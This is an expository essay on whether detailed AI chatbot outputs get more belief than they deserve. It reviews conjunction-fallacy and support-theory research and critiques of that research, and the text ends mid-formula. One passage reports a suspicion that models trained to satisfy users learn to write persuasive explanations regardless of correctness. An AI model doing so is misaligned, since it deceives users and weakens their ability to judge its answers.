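# Do more detailed AI outputs get more belief than they deserve?

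## What detail does to probability, and when belief is undeserved

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, rarely give a bare answer. A user who asks whether a bill will pass usually also gets a date, a likely vote count and several reasons, and one who asks about the next decade can get pages of linked events. Some of this detail helps a reader decide what to believe, but some adds conditions that must also be met for the claim to come true. Psychologists found decades before large language models existed that people often judge a more detailed story more likely than a sparse one, even when that is logically impossible. To tell whether readers make the same mistake with AI outputs, we need to know how much belief a detailed output deserves, starting with how detail affects its probability.

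### Credence and the conjunction rule

Belief comes in degrees. A person can be certain of being alive, fairly confident of catching a train and doubtful about tomorrow's weather. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* writes 80% confidence in something as a credence of 0.8.

Most philosophers who work with credences accept two norms. First, credences at any one time should follow the rules of probability, so that none is negative, the credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a claim equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Second, when a person gets new evidence, they should reduce to zero their credence in every possibility it rules out and scale up the rest in proportion.

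The conjunction rule follows from the requirement about sums. "A and B" is never more probable than A alone, because the cases where A and B are both true are among the cases where A is true:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, note that the rule holds whether or not A and B are related, and that it doesn't require repeated trials. In their example, the probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed, even though he is one man with one marital status. "Divorced" therefore cannot be more probable than "unmarried". Adding a condition to a claim lowers its probability unless the claim already guarantees that condition.

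### Six likely steps

Adding one condition to a story may lower its probability only slightly, but the reductions compound. Take an invented scenario: an AI company releases a powerful model, a competitor rushes out its own, the rushed model causes a serious accident, the government opens an inquiry, the legislature passes a licensing law, and the company moves its research abroad. Suppose each step has a probability of 0.8, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability that the story is true up to each step is then 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41, 0.33, and 0.26. By the fourth step the story is already more likely to be false than true, and the whole of it has about a one in four chance, even though no single step looks doubtful to someone reading line by line.

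The words "given that all the earlier ones have happened" carry the calculation. The general formula is

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_6) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_6 \mid A_1, \dots, A_5)$$

where the upright bar means "given". Probabilities judged separately, without regard to the earlier steps, do not settle the answer. If two events each have a probability of 0.8, they happen together with probability 0.64 when they are unrelated, 0.8 when one happens exactly when the other does, and as little as 0.6 when they tend to exclude each other. Simple multiplication is safe for unrelated events, such as the draws from two boxes of marbles that Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, use as an illustration: a 0.5 chance of black from one box and 0.8 from the other make 0.4 for two black marbles.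 Events in a scenario are seldom unrelated.

In a well-known forecast from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied these to get about 2%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, looked back at the forecast after Trump had passed four of the six. By Silver's numbers, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, while bettors in prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky thinks Silver's mistake was probably to judge the later stages with the Trump of 2015 in mind, rather than a candidate who had already beaten expectations four times.

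Yudkowsky goes further and advises against the method altogether. He argues that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can bring any final estimate close to zero. Commenters on the essay objected that the mistakes are in the inputs, not the method, and one recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, routinely multiplied the probabilities of stages. The objection looks right about the mathematics, since the formula is a theorem, but Yudkowsky's warning is that people struggle to choose realistic probabilities to put into it.

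He also notes that a listed stage may not be necessary, because events can reach the same outcome by another route. In the invented scenario, 0.26 is the probability of that exact path. The company might move abroad for tax reasons without an accident or a licensing law, so the probability that it moves at all can be much higher.

### Two kinds of detail, and length

Everything so far concerns *narrowing detail*, which becomes part of the claim, such as a date, a cause, an actor or a tighter number. "The factory will close in March because its main supplier has failed" is a narrower claim than "The factory will close", and it can be wrong about the month or the cause even if the factory closes. *Supporting detail* is offered as a reason for a claim, such as an explanation, a fact or a citation. A reader who learns that the factory's orders have halved can reasonably become more confident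 that it will close.

Tversky and Kahneman use a courtroom example to distinguish guesses from evidence. An attorney who fills in guesses about motive or method may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although the guesses can only lower the probability of the full account. An attorney who produces a receipt for the murder weapon is adding evidence.

An explanation can both give evidence for an answer and add claims that could be wrong, and explanations usually do both. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 0.5 that a chatbot's answer is right, and that sound-looking explanations come with 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Of 100 such answers, 40 right ones and 20 wrong ones would have a sound-looking explanation, so a reader who sees one should raise their credence to 40/60, or about 0.67. The credence that the answer is right *and* every step of the explanation is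 correct must still be no higher than 0.67, and it will often be much lower. The increase is compatible with the conjunction rule because the rule compares two claims on the same evidence, whereas reading the explanation changes the evidence.

Philosophers defend a related kind of reasoning called abduction, or inference to the best explanation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone hears that Tim and Harry have been jogging together and concludes that they are friends again. Many philosophers hold that this conclusion may be warranted because, if true, it would best explain the jogging. So a good explanation can deserve some belief. In the chatbot case, how much it deserves depends on the second invented percentage, the share of wrong answers that also come with a sound-looking explanation. If that share were 80%, the reader's belief should stay at 0.5.

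Length is a separate matter. Restatement and pleasantries can double the size of a text without adding a condition or a reason, while the single word "Tuesday" can narrow a forecast sharply. Readers may still respond to length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long versions also contained more reasoning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

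### Plausible and probable

Detail that narrows a story makes it less probable but can make it more *plausible*, and in ordinary speech the two words mean almost the same thing. Connell and Keane (2006), in *A Model of Plausibility*, define a plausible scenario as one that fits prior knowledge well, with many sources of corroboration, no convoluted explanation and little conjecture. "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" fits this definition well, while "The balloon landed on the pin and melted" fits it badly because the reader has to imagine a very hot pin. In their earlier experiments, people rated scenarios with an obvious causal link as more plausible than scenarios in which one event merely followed another.

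Plausibility in this sense does not obey the conjunction rule. The bursting makes the balloon story more coherent, but "landed on the pin and burst" is still no more probable than "landed on the pin". Anyone who judges probability by coherence will err in favor of the fuller story.

People do seem to conflate plausibility with probability. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked participants for extreme future values on questions about coronavirus and the housing market in Britain. Some were told the values should still be "probable", others that they should still be "plausible". The two groups' numbers did not differ significantly, and a follow-up analysis found that participants interpreted the words in similar ways. Participants gave more extreme values only when the word was "surprising". This is evidence about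 how people use the words, but it doesn't establish how much a coherent story shifts their credence.

### Undeserved credence

The Rebus Community's *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* introduces students to the Bayesian approach, in which the strength of the evidence for a claim determines how strongly a person ought to believe it. *Undeserved credence* is credence higher than is supported by the available evidence, including what the reader knows about the source's reliability. Someone who gives 0.95 to a claim on evidence that supports 0.6 has given it undeserved credence, even if they are lucky and the claim is true. Giving 0.6 to a claim that turns out false may not be a mistake, because the evidence may have supported 0.6.

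For this reason a single answer seldom exposes the error. Researchers look at many answers together, and they use two kinds of measurement.

*Calibration* compares confidence with accuracy. If a reader is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they hold with 0.8 confidence are right. Steyvers and colleagues measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort judgments into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a reader has 0.9 confidence in 60 answers, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 0.6 confidence in another 40, of which 24 (60%) are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12. The error doesn't show whether the reader was overconfident or underconfident, so one has to check that separately.

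The same researchers also study the *calibration gap*, the difference between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns internally to its answer, and users do not normally see this number. In a toy example, the model's confidence is 0.46 and the reader's is 0.95.

*Discrimination* is how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how much they trust answers overall. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader gave more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When readers only accept or reject each answer, we compare the share of right answers they accept with the share of wrong answers they accept.

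A reader can be well calibrated but unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. If a source is right 70% of the time, a reader who gives every answer a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers are right. A reader who gives 0.95 to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one separates them perfectly but is far too confident in the wrong ones.

The distinction matters most when researchers compare ways of presenting an answer. In the invented example below, readers judge 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong.

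| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Answer with explanation | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Answer with a useful check | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 | 70 |

The explanation raises acceptance from 50 answers to 70, which would look like a success in a study that measured only right answers. But acceptance of wrong answers also rises by 20 points, and readers reach no more correct verdicts than before. The explanation makes readers more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which only the useful check improves.

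Whether the extra trust helps or hurts depends on how reliable the model is. If 90 of the 100 answers were right and readers accepted the same shares, the explanation would raise the number of correct verdicts from 60 to 76, because accepting more answers produces more correct verdicts when most of the answers are right. The explanation still wouldn't help readers tell which answers to doubt.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of them deliberately wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. As in the invented example, the group with explanations accepted more wrong answers, but acceptance of right answers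 rose by more, so participants were somewhat better at telling right from wrong. The paper concludes that such explanations are persuasive but not informative, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. With 25 participants in each group, neither that conclusion nor the apparent improvement is secure.

People can also have trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones when a chatbot displays its confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, shown with various confidence indicators. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation.

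There are three main views on detail in AI outputs. The first is that detail misleads, because people mistake a full story's coherence for probability and believe it more as conditions are added. The second is that detail is often good evidence, because knowledgeable sources can usually supply particulars that bluffing sources often cannot. The third is that AI training makes detail a poor sign of truth. Palod and colleagues suspect that models trained to satisfy users learn to write persuasive explanations whether or not the answer is right.

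## The view that added detail misleads readers

People who hold that detail misleads usually start from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on whether people's judgments of probability obey the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman began these experiments in 1974. By 1983 they had put dozens of problems to more than 3,000 people and found violations among undergraduates, doctors and professional forecasters.

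### Linda the bank teller

The best-known problem describes a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants read this description and ranked eight statements about Linda from most to least probable. Five were filler, such as that she works in a bookstore and takes yoga classes. The other three were that she is active in the feminist movement, that she is a bank teller, and that she is both. Tversky and Kahneman wrote the description to sound like a feminist and unlike a bank teller.

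Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so a person cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Yet 89% of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". So did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses on the subject.

In an indirect version, each participant's list contained either the combined statement or its separate parts, so no one could compare the two. On a scale where 1 was most probable, undergraduates gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4. Undergraduates who saw all the statements on one list gave the same averages. Tversky and Kahneman had expected even untrained people to notice the overlap when they saw both statements, and they then tried what they call "a series of increasingly desperate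 manipulations" to make it obvious.

| Task | Participants | Put "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
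| Rate each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

The "whether or not" wording was meant to address one innocent explanation, that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. It reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Another 58 undergraduates read an argument for each ranking. One argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The second was more convincing to 65% of them. Most did not defend their answers afterwards. One accepted the rule and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

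The graduate students in the last row did much better than the undergraduates who used the same scale, and Tversky and Kahneman credit the graduate students' training in statistics. But in the indirect version, people with advanced training ranked the statements much as beginners did. Training seems to have helped people catch the error when the comparison was easy to see, but not to have changed the intuition behind it.

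### The forecasters of 1982

Readers rarely see a detailed forecast beside a simpler version of it. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. Each person saw only one of two scenarios. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year.

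Participants answered on a nine-point scale running from "less than .01%" to "50% or more". The geometric mean, an average that suits estimates spread over several powers of ten, was 0.14% for the suspension alone. It was more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together, even though that required both events to happen.

Two other problems showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. Forecasters estimated the probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. In April 1982, students at the University of British Columbia gave a mean estimate of 2.2% for the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Other students, asked about a California earthquake causing a flood that deadly, gave a mean estimate of 3.1%.

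No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each judged only one of the two statements. Tversky and Kahneman therefore reserve the term *conjunction fallacy* for people who compare both statements directly and rate the more detailed one as more probable. They call a discrepancy between separate groups a *conjunction error*. They think the separate-group design may be more realistic, because a doctor, judge or political analyst usually considers one target event and has no reason to look for a broader or narrower version of it. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot how a trade dispute will end reads one detailed answer, with no plainer one to compare it to.

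The threefold difference here amounts to only a third of a percentage point, and the experiment doesn't show whether detail would also triple an estimate of 20%. Tversky and Kahneman also say that they built their problems to elicit errors, so the percentages do not measure how often people err in daily life. They add that an outright violation is only the extreme symptom of a more common tendency to overestimate whatever is representative or easy to bring to mind. If they are right, detail can inflate a reader's confidence in many cases where no violation would show up.

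### Why a fuller story seems more likely

Their main explanation is *representativeness*, or how closely an outcome matches a mental model of the person or process that would produce it. Being a feminist matches the model of Linda, being a bank teller doesn't, and being both falls in between. When 88 undergraduates ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, 85% put them in that order. Across the statements, the average ranks for resemblance and probability had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is the maximum.

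A correlation that high suggests that people judged probability by resemblance. Another test supports this. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the personality sketch and described Linda only as "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule. The word "and" therefore caused little trouble when there was no personality for the extra detail to match.

In forecasts, a causal link between details can also make the longer option seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 undergraduates about Mr. F., chosen by chance from a health survey of adult men. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second option. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the link by making the age describe a different man, so that the longer option became "Mr. F. has had a heart attack and Mr.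 G. is over 55". Errors fell to 29%, although Mr. G. was as likely to be over 55 as Mr. F. was.

Adding a motive can make a crime seem more likely in the same way. In one problem, a businessman with a conviction for smuggling was under police investigation, and students ranked the possible findings by likelihood. The finding that he "killed one of his employees" was ranked above the finding that he was a drug addict by 23% of the students who saw it, compared with 50% of those who instead saw "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police". Tversky and Kahneman conclude from several such problems that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act reasonably well, is fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind at once.

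They also suggest that a cause distorts the estimate because people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the two are together. A forecaster reading about Poland may think that an invasion would very probably lead to a break in relations, and that high conditional probability then raises the estimate that both will happen. The estimate rises only part of the way to the conditional probability. In another version of the heart attack problem, students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group, asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, said 59%. If the first group had misread their question as the second group's, the two figures should have been about the same.

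Not every added detail makes a story more believable. People correctly judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either half alone. Tversky and Kahneman say that an arbitrary extra condition usually makes an event *less* representative, and that the danger comes from conditions that fit the story. The conjunction effect has rival explanations, and *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* notes that none is generally accepted.

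### Support theory

In the problems so far, the longer statement described a narrower event. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler later studied descriptions that differ in detail but refer to the same event. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" cover the same deaths, so they have the same probability. Replacing the short description with the list is called *unpacking*.

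*Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Koehler, proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions instead of events. Each description A has some support, written s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. That strength may come from data or from an impression such as resemblance. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

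$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

The theory's other main assumption is that unpacking generally adds support. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write it as follows for an event H that can happen in two separate ways, a and b:

$$s(H) \le s(H_a \text{ or } H_b) \le s(H_a) + s(H_b)$$

People give a general description no more support than a list of its parts, and they give the list no more support than the parts get in total when judged one at a time. The second inequality comes from Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997).

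In an invented case, a reader wonders whether a merger will fail, and the evidence gives "it will fail" a support of 4 and "it will go through" a support of 6. The judged probability of failure is 4/10, or 0.4. A chatbot then says that regulators could block the deal, shareholders could vote it down, or it could collapse for some other reason. If this list has a support of 6, the judged probability of failure rises to 6/12, or 0.5, although the reader has learned nothing about this merger. If the chatbot had instead listed ways the merger could go through, the judged probability of failure would have fallen.

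Koehler and his coauthors give two reasons why support grows. A list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and it can make the ones they already knew about more prominent. Rottenstreich and Tversky asked one group how probable it was that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another how probable it was that the trial would end in a not-guilty verdict or a hung jury. The second group gave the higher median estimate, perhaps because the first had forgotten that juries can deadlock.

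Doctors routinely consider alternative diagnoses, which makes them a demanding test of whether possibilities seem more likely when they are spelled out. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford the same description of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" covered the same possibilities but got 69% in total. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

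The team then described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, survive the admission but die within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. A doctor asked about one outcome would hardly forget that the patient might live for a longer or shorter time, so Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the result to attention rather than memory.

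To test whether people overestimate whatever they are asked about, the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that the man would survive his stay, and half judged the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to nearly 100% and suggest no such general tendency. Estimates were inflated when people judged one specific possibility against several unnamed ones.

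Many detailed forecasts describe one path at length and group all the others together without naming them. Brenner and Koehler, in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, explain that grouping alternatives together reduces their apparent support, which inflates the judged probability of the hypothesis being considered.

Background information can further inflate probability judgments even when it favors no particular answer. Koehler and colleagues told 115 students and staff at Stanford that certain students each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course that each had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major separately, and all but seven gave the four majors a total above 100%. The totals were higher when the course was typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was unusual, such as modern physics.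 A typical course fits all four majors, but it cannot make all four more probable at once. A forecast padded with relevant facts that don't favor any outcome could affect readers in the same way, though this experiment tested only one-line descriptions.

### When a longer list lowers the estimate

Later experiments found limits to support theory. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) varied whether the examples listed for a category were typical of it. Listing typical examples didn't change people's probability estimates, and listing atypical ones lowered them. For example, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", although both phrases cover the same deaths.

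In an earlier experiment, reported in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States to judge the probability of events, such as whether a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals hates some types of pets. The average estimate was 56.2% for the general descriptions, 57.3% when the question named a fitting example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") and 44.6% when it named a poor one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Other students memorized a list of words that included the poor example before they answered the general question. Their average was 55.0%, so having the example in mind did not lower the estimate the way naming it in the question did.

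Sloman and his coauthors explain this by *narrow interpretation*. The phrase "a disease" makes readers think of typical fatal diseases, while "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" makes them think mainly of the three named. The listed examples can therefore replace better ones that readers would have thought of unprompted. The variety of the examples also matters. In four experiments with 1,115 people, reported in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai found that lists of dissimilar examples (such as Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki for European cities) generally led to higher estimates than lists of similar ones (such as Warsaw, Budapest and Prague).

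Detail can also make an event seem less likely by making it harder to take in. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found in six studies that unpacking an event often lowered people's estimates of its likelihood, especially when the details were already easy to bring to mind. They argue that people take the loss of simplicity as a sign that the event is improbable. Estimates can also fall when people learn several pathways to an outcome and the probability of each. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* traces this partly to a small share of participants who gave very low answers, and reports that helping people understand the numbers weakened the effect.

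These findings show that more detail does not always increase belief. They are more consistent with Tversky and Kahneman's claim about details that fit. The doctors' lists, which raised estimates, named diagnoses that any doctor would take seriously in such a patient, while the lists that lowered estimates named poor examples. But typical examples had no effect in the experiments by Sloman and his coauthors, where support theory generally predicts a rise. A list of ways an outcome could happen, whether written by a person or an AI model, may therefore raise, lower or not change a reader's estimate of the outcome's likelihood, depending on which ways it names and whether the reader had already thought of them.

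### Imagining the outcome

A detailed scenario leads readers to picture events, and picturing an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although neither group had been given any news about the candidates.

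Carroll's explanation was *availability*, the tendency to judge how likely or common something is by how easily it comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrate it with seven-letter words. Students asked how many ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel gave a median of 13.4. Others, asked about those with "n" in the sixth position, gave 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in that position. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of. In a separate test, students given a minute to list examples produced an average of 6.4 ending in "ing", compared with 2.9 with "n" in the sixth position.

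Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, brought together experiments in which people became more confident of an outcome after imagining it or explaining why it might happen. Koehler argued that both tasks require people to temporarily treat the outcome as true, so they interpret the evidence on that assumption and find it harder to think of alternatives. A reader who follows a chatbot's account of how a war would begin is doing something similar. In most of these experiments, though, people produced the image or explanation themselves, and reading someone else's may have a weaker effect.

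### *Burdensome Details*

Yudkowsky applied the forecasting experiment to predictions about future technology in *Burdensome Details* (2007). He worried that futurists could tell stories that sounded highly plausible but were very unlikely, and that audiences would accept many unsupported claims because they were bundled around a few strong ones.

Yudkowsky's main example is a conversation with someone captivated by a theory that universes replicate because advanced civilizations manufacture black holes. He replied that universes are more likely to replicate for *any* reason than for that particular one. His point was that the theory's supporters offer evidence that universes replicate, and listeners treat it as evidence for the whole theory. In the terms used earlier, supporting detail for one claim makes narrowing details more believable even when they have no support of their own. He recommends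 separating the claims and asking how anyone could know each one. For example, if a story about a future arms race says that China will break the treaty, a reader would ask why it has to be China.

Yudkowsky also wants readers to feel how each added condition lowers the probability of a story. He measures the drop in bits, where one bit halves the probability. If Ronald Reagan had a 1 in 2 chance of cutting support for local governments (one bit) and a 1 in 16 chance of supporting unwed mothers (four bits), the chance of his doing both would be 1 in 32 (five bits), provided the two were unrelated. Yudkowsky says the forecasters who read about Poland should have divided their estimates by at least four. Dividing by about 3.4 would have made the two groups' estimates equal, so four is roughly the least that would put the longer story below the shorter one.

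That advice assumes that the forecasters who read the longer story made the mistake. A commenter on the essay disputed this. Suppose an invasion of Poland was the only likely cause of a break in relations, and nobody would have thought of it unprompted, but anyone who did would see that it was fairly likely. The forecasters who read about Poland could then reasonably have given a higher figure, because they knew something the others didn't. The commenter thought the error was the other forecasters' failure of imagination rather than a conjunction fallacy.

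Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support this objection. They thought the gap was smaller in the oil problem because a large drop in consumption already brings a price rise to mind, so mentioning the rise added little. They also found that mentioning a motive had an effect when the motive was not obvious. Both observations fit the idea that a detail works partly by pointing out a way the event could happen. The objection does not explain the direct versions of the Linda problem, where people saw both statements and still ranked the narrower one as more likely.

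Another commenter replied that at least one group in Istanbul was still mistaken. A break from any cause cannot be less likely than an invasion and a break together, so either the 0.14% estimate for the break was too low, the 0.47% estimate for both events was too high, or both estimates were wrong. The experiment cannot show which group was mistaken. A reader of *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky's companion essay, pointed out that a forecaster who knows about the bias and sees only the long version can suspect that a shorter version would have received a lower figure, but does not know how much lower, or whether that figure would have been closer to the truth.

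## The view that detail is often good evidence

Many psychologists and philosophers think Tversky and Kahneman's participants reasoned better than their answers suggest. Some argue that participants were answering a different question from the one the experimenters intended. Others argue that participants followed the right rules but had unreliable memories, or that people can learn something about a source from the detail it gives. These critics all accept the conjunction rule, which says that for one reader with one body of evidence, a detailed claim never deserves more credence than the general claim it contains. The disagreement is about how often people who seem to break the rule have made a mistake, and whether that mistake makes them trust detail too much.

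### What people take "probable" to mean

"Probable" has a precise meaning in mathematics and several looser ones in conversation. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that a thesaurus lists it with "plausible", "believable" and "conceivable". Someone who thinks the Linda question is about plausibility can rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" without breaking any law of probability.

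Hertwig and Gigerenzer also explain why people would choose that meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice held that listeners expect what a speaker says to be relevant. On the mathematical reading, the paragraph about Linda's politics is irrelevant, because nobody needs it to see that bank tellers include feminist bank tellers. Participants who assume the paragraph is relevant will look for a reading that makes it so.

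To find out how people understood the problem, the researchers gave it to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the task to an imaginary person who didn't know the word "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 rule-breakers gave no mathematical paraphrase. The most common substitute was "possibility".

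In a second experiment, students in Salzburg first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave the description a purpose before the probability question. Violations of the conjunction rule fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud.

Asking how many people belonged to each group helped most. Asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists or both, none of 20 students in one experiment and 3 of 23 in another broke the rule. When the researchers instead asked for the "probability" that a woman chosen at random from the 200 belonged to each group, 67% broke it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed about 30 percentage points of the improvement over the original problem to asking for estimates instead of rankings.

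Some people may also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, although Tversky and Kahneman's "whether or not" wording was meant to rule out that reading. Hertwig and Gigerenzer describe an experiment by Dulany and Hilton in which 32 of 61 people broke the conjunction rule, but only half of those 32 said they had taken "bank teller" to include feminists. Counting only that half as mistaken lowers the error rate from 52% to 26%.

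Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated the argument about wording. They offered people $25 if a sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it couldn't come up unless the shorter one did. More than 60% chose the longer sequence, although the question did not mention probability. Hertwig and Gigerenzer answer that some people may have ignored the order and bet on the number of each color. Two greens and four reds in six rolls are more likely than one green and four reds in five (0.082 against 0.041).

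Other betting experiments are harder to explain away, because the fallacy persisted in them. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2014), who are also critics of Tversky and Kahneman, review studies in which people placed bets or chose among "A", "A and B" and "A and not B". The fallacy rate there fell from over 80% to between 10% and 50%.

The comparisons between separate groups are a bigger problem for this argument, because a person who sees only one statement can't contrast it with another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that, even then, nothing in the Linda problem suggests to that person that the question is mathematical. But the forecasters in Istanbul chose from a scale of percentages, so they are unlikely to have thought they were being asked what was "plausible".

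Hertwig and Gigerenzer also found a reversal of this kind when they asked for counts. They repeated the problem about seven-letter words, using 2,000 words of a novel. People who saw only the question about words ending in "ing" expected 425 on average, and people who saw only the question about words with "n" in the sixth position expected 212. A third group saw both questions and gave averages of 282 and 457, which are in the right order. Frequency questions sometimes remove the difference between groups, as Costello and Watts note of an experiment by Mellers and colleagues, but they did not do so here.

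Hertwig and Gigerenzer conclude that researchers should be very cautious with such comparisons, because each question brings its own context to mind. This is a fair reason not to call either group inconsistent, but it is less reassuring for someone reading a chatbot's forecast, who normally sees only the detailed version.

By the argument about wording, then, people who meant that "feminist bank teller" fits Linda better made no mistake, but using that judgment as a probability is still an error. An example is preparing for one detailed scenario and neglecting the other ways the same thing could happen.

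### Correct rules and a noisy memory

Costello and Watts accept that people commit the fallacy but explain it without representativeness. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting. Someone judging how often it rains in Ireland goes through remembered days and counts the rainy ones. Each day carries a small chance, d, of a miscount, so that a rainy day passes for a dry one or the reverse. The average estimate is then

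$$(1 - 2d) \times P(A) + d$$

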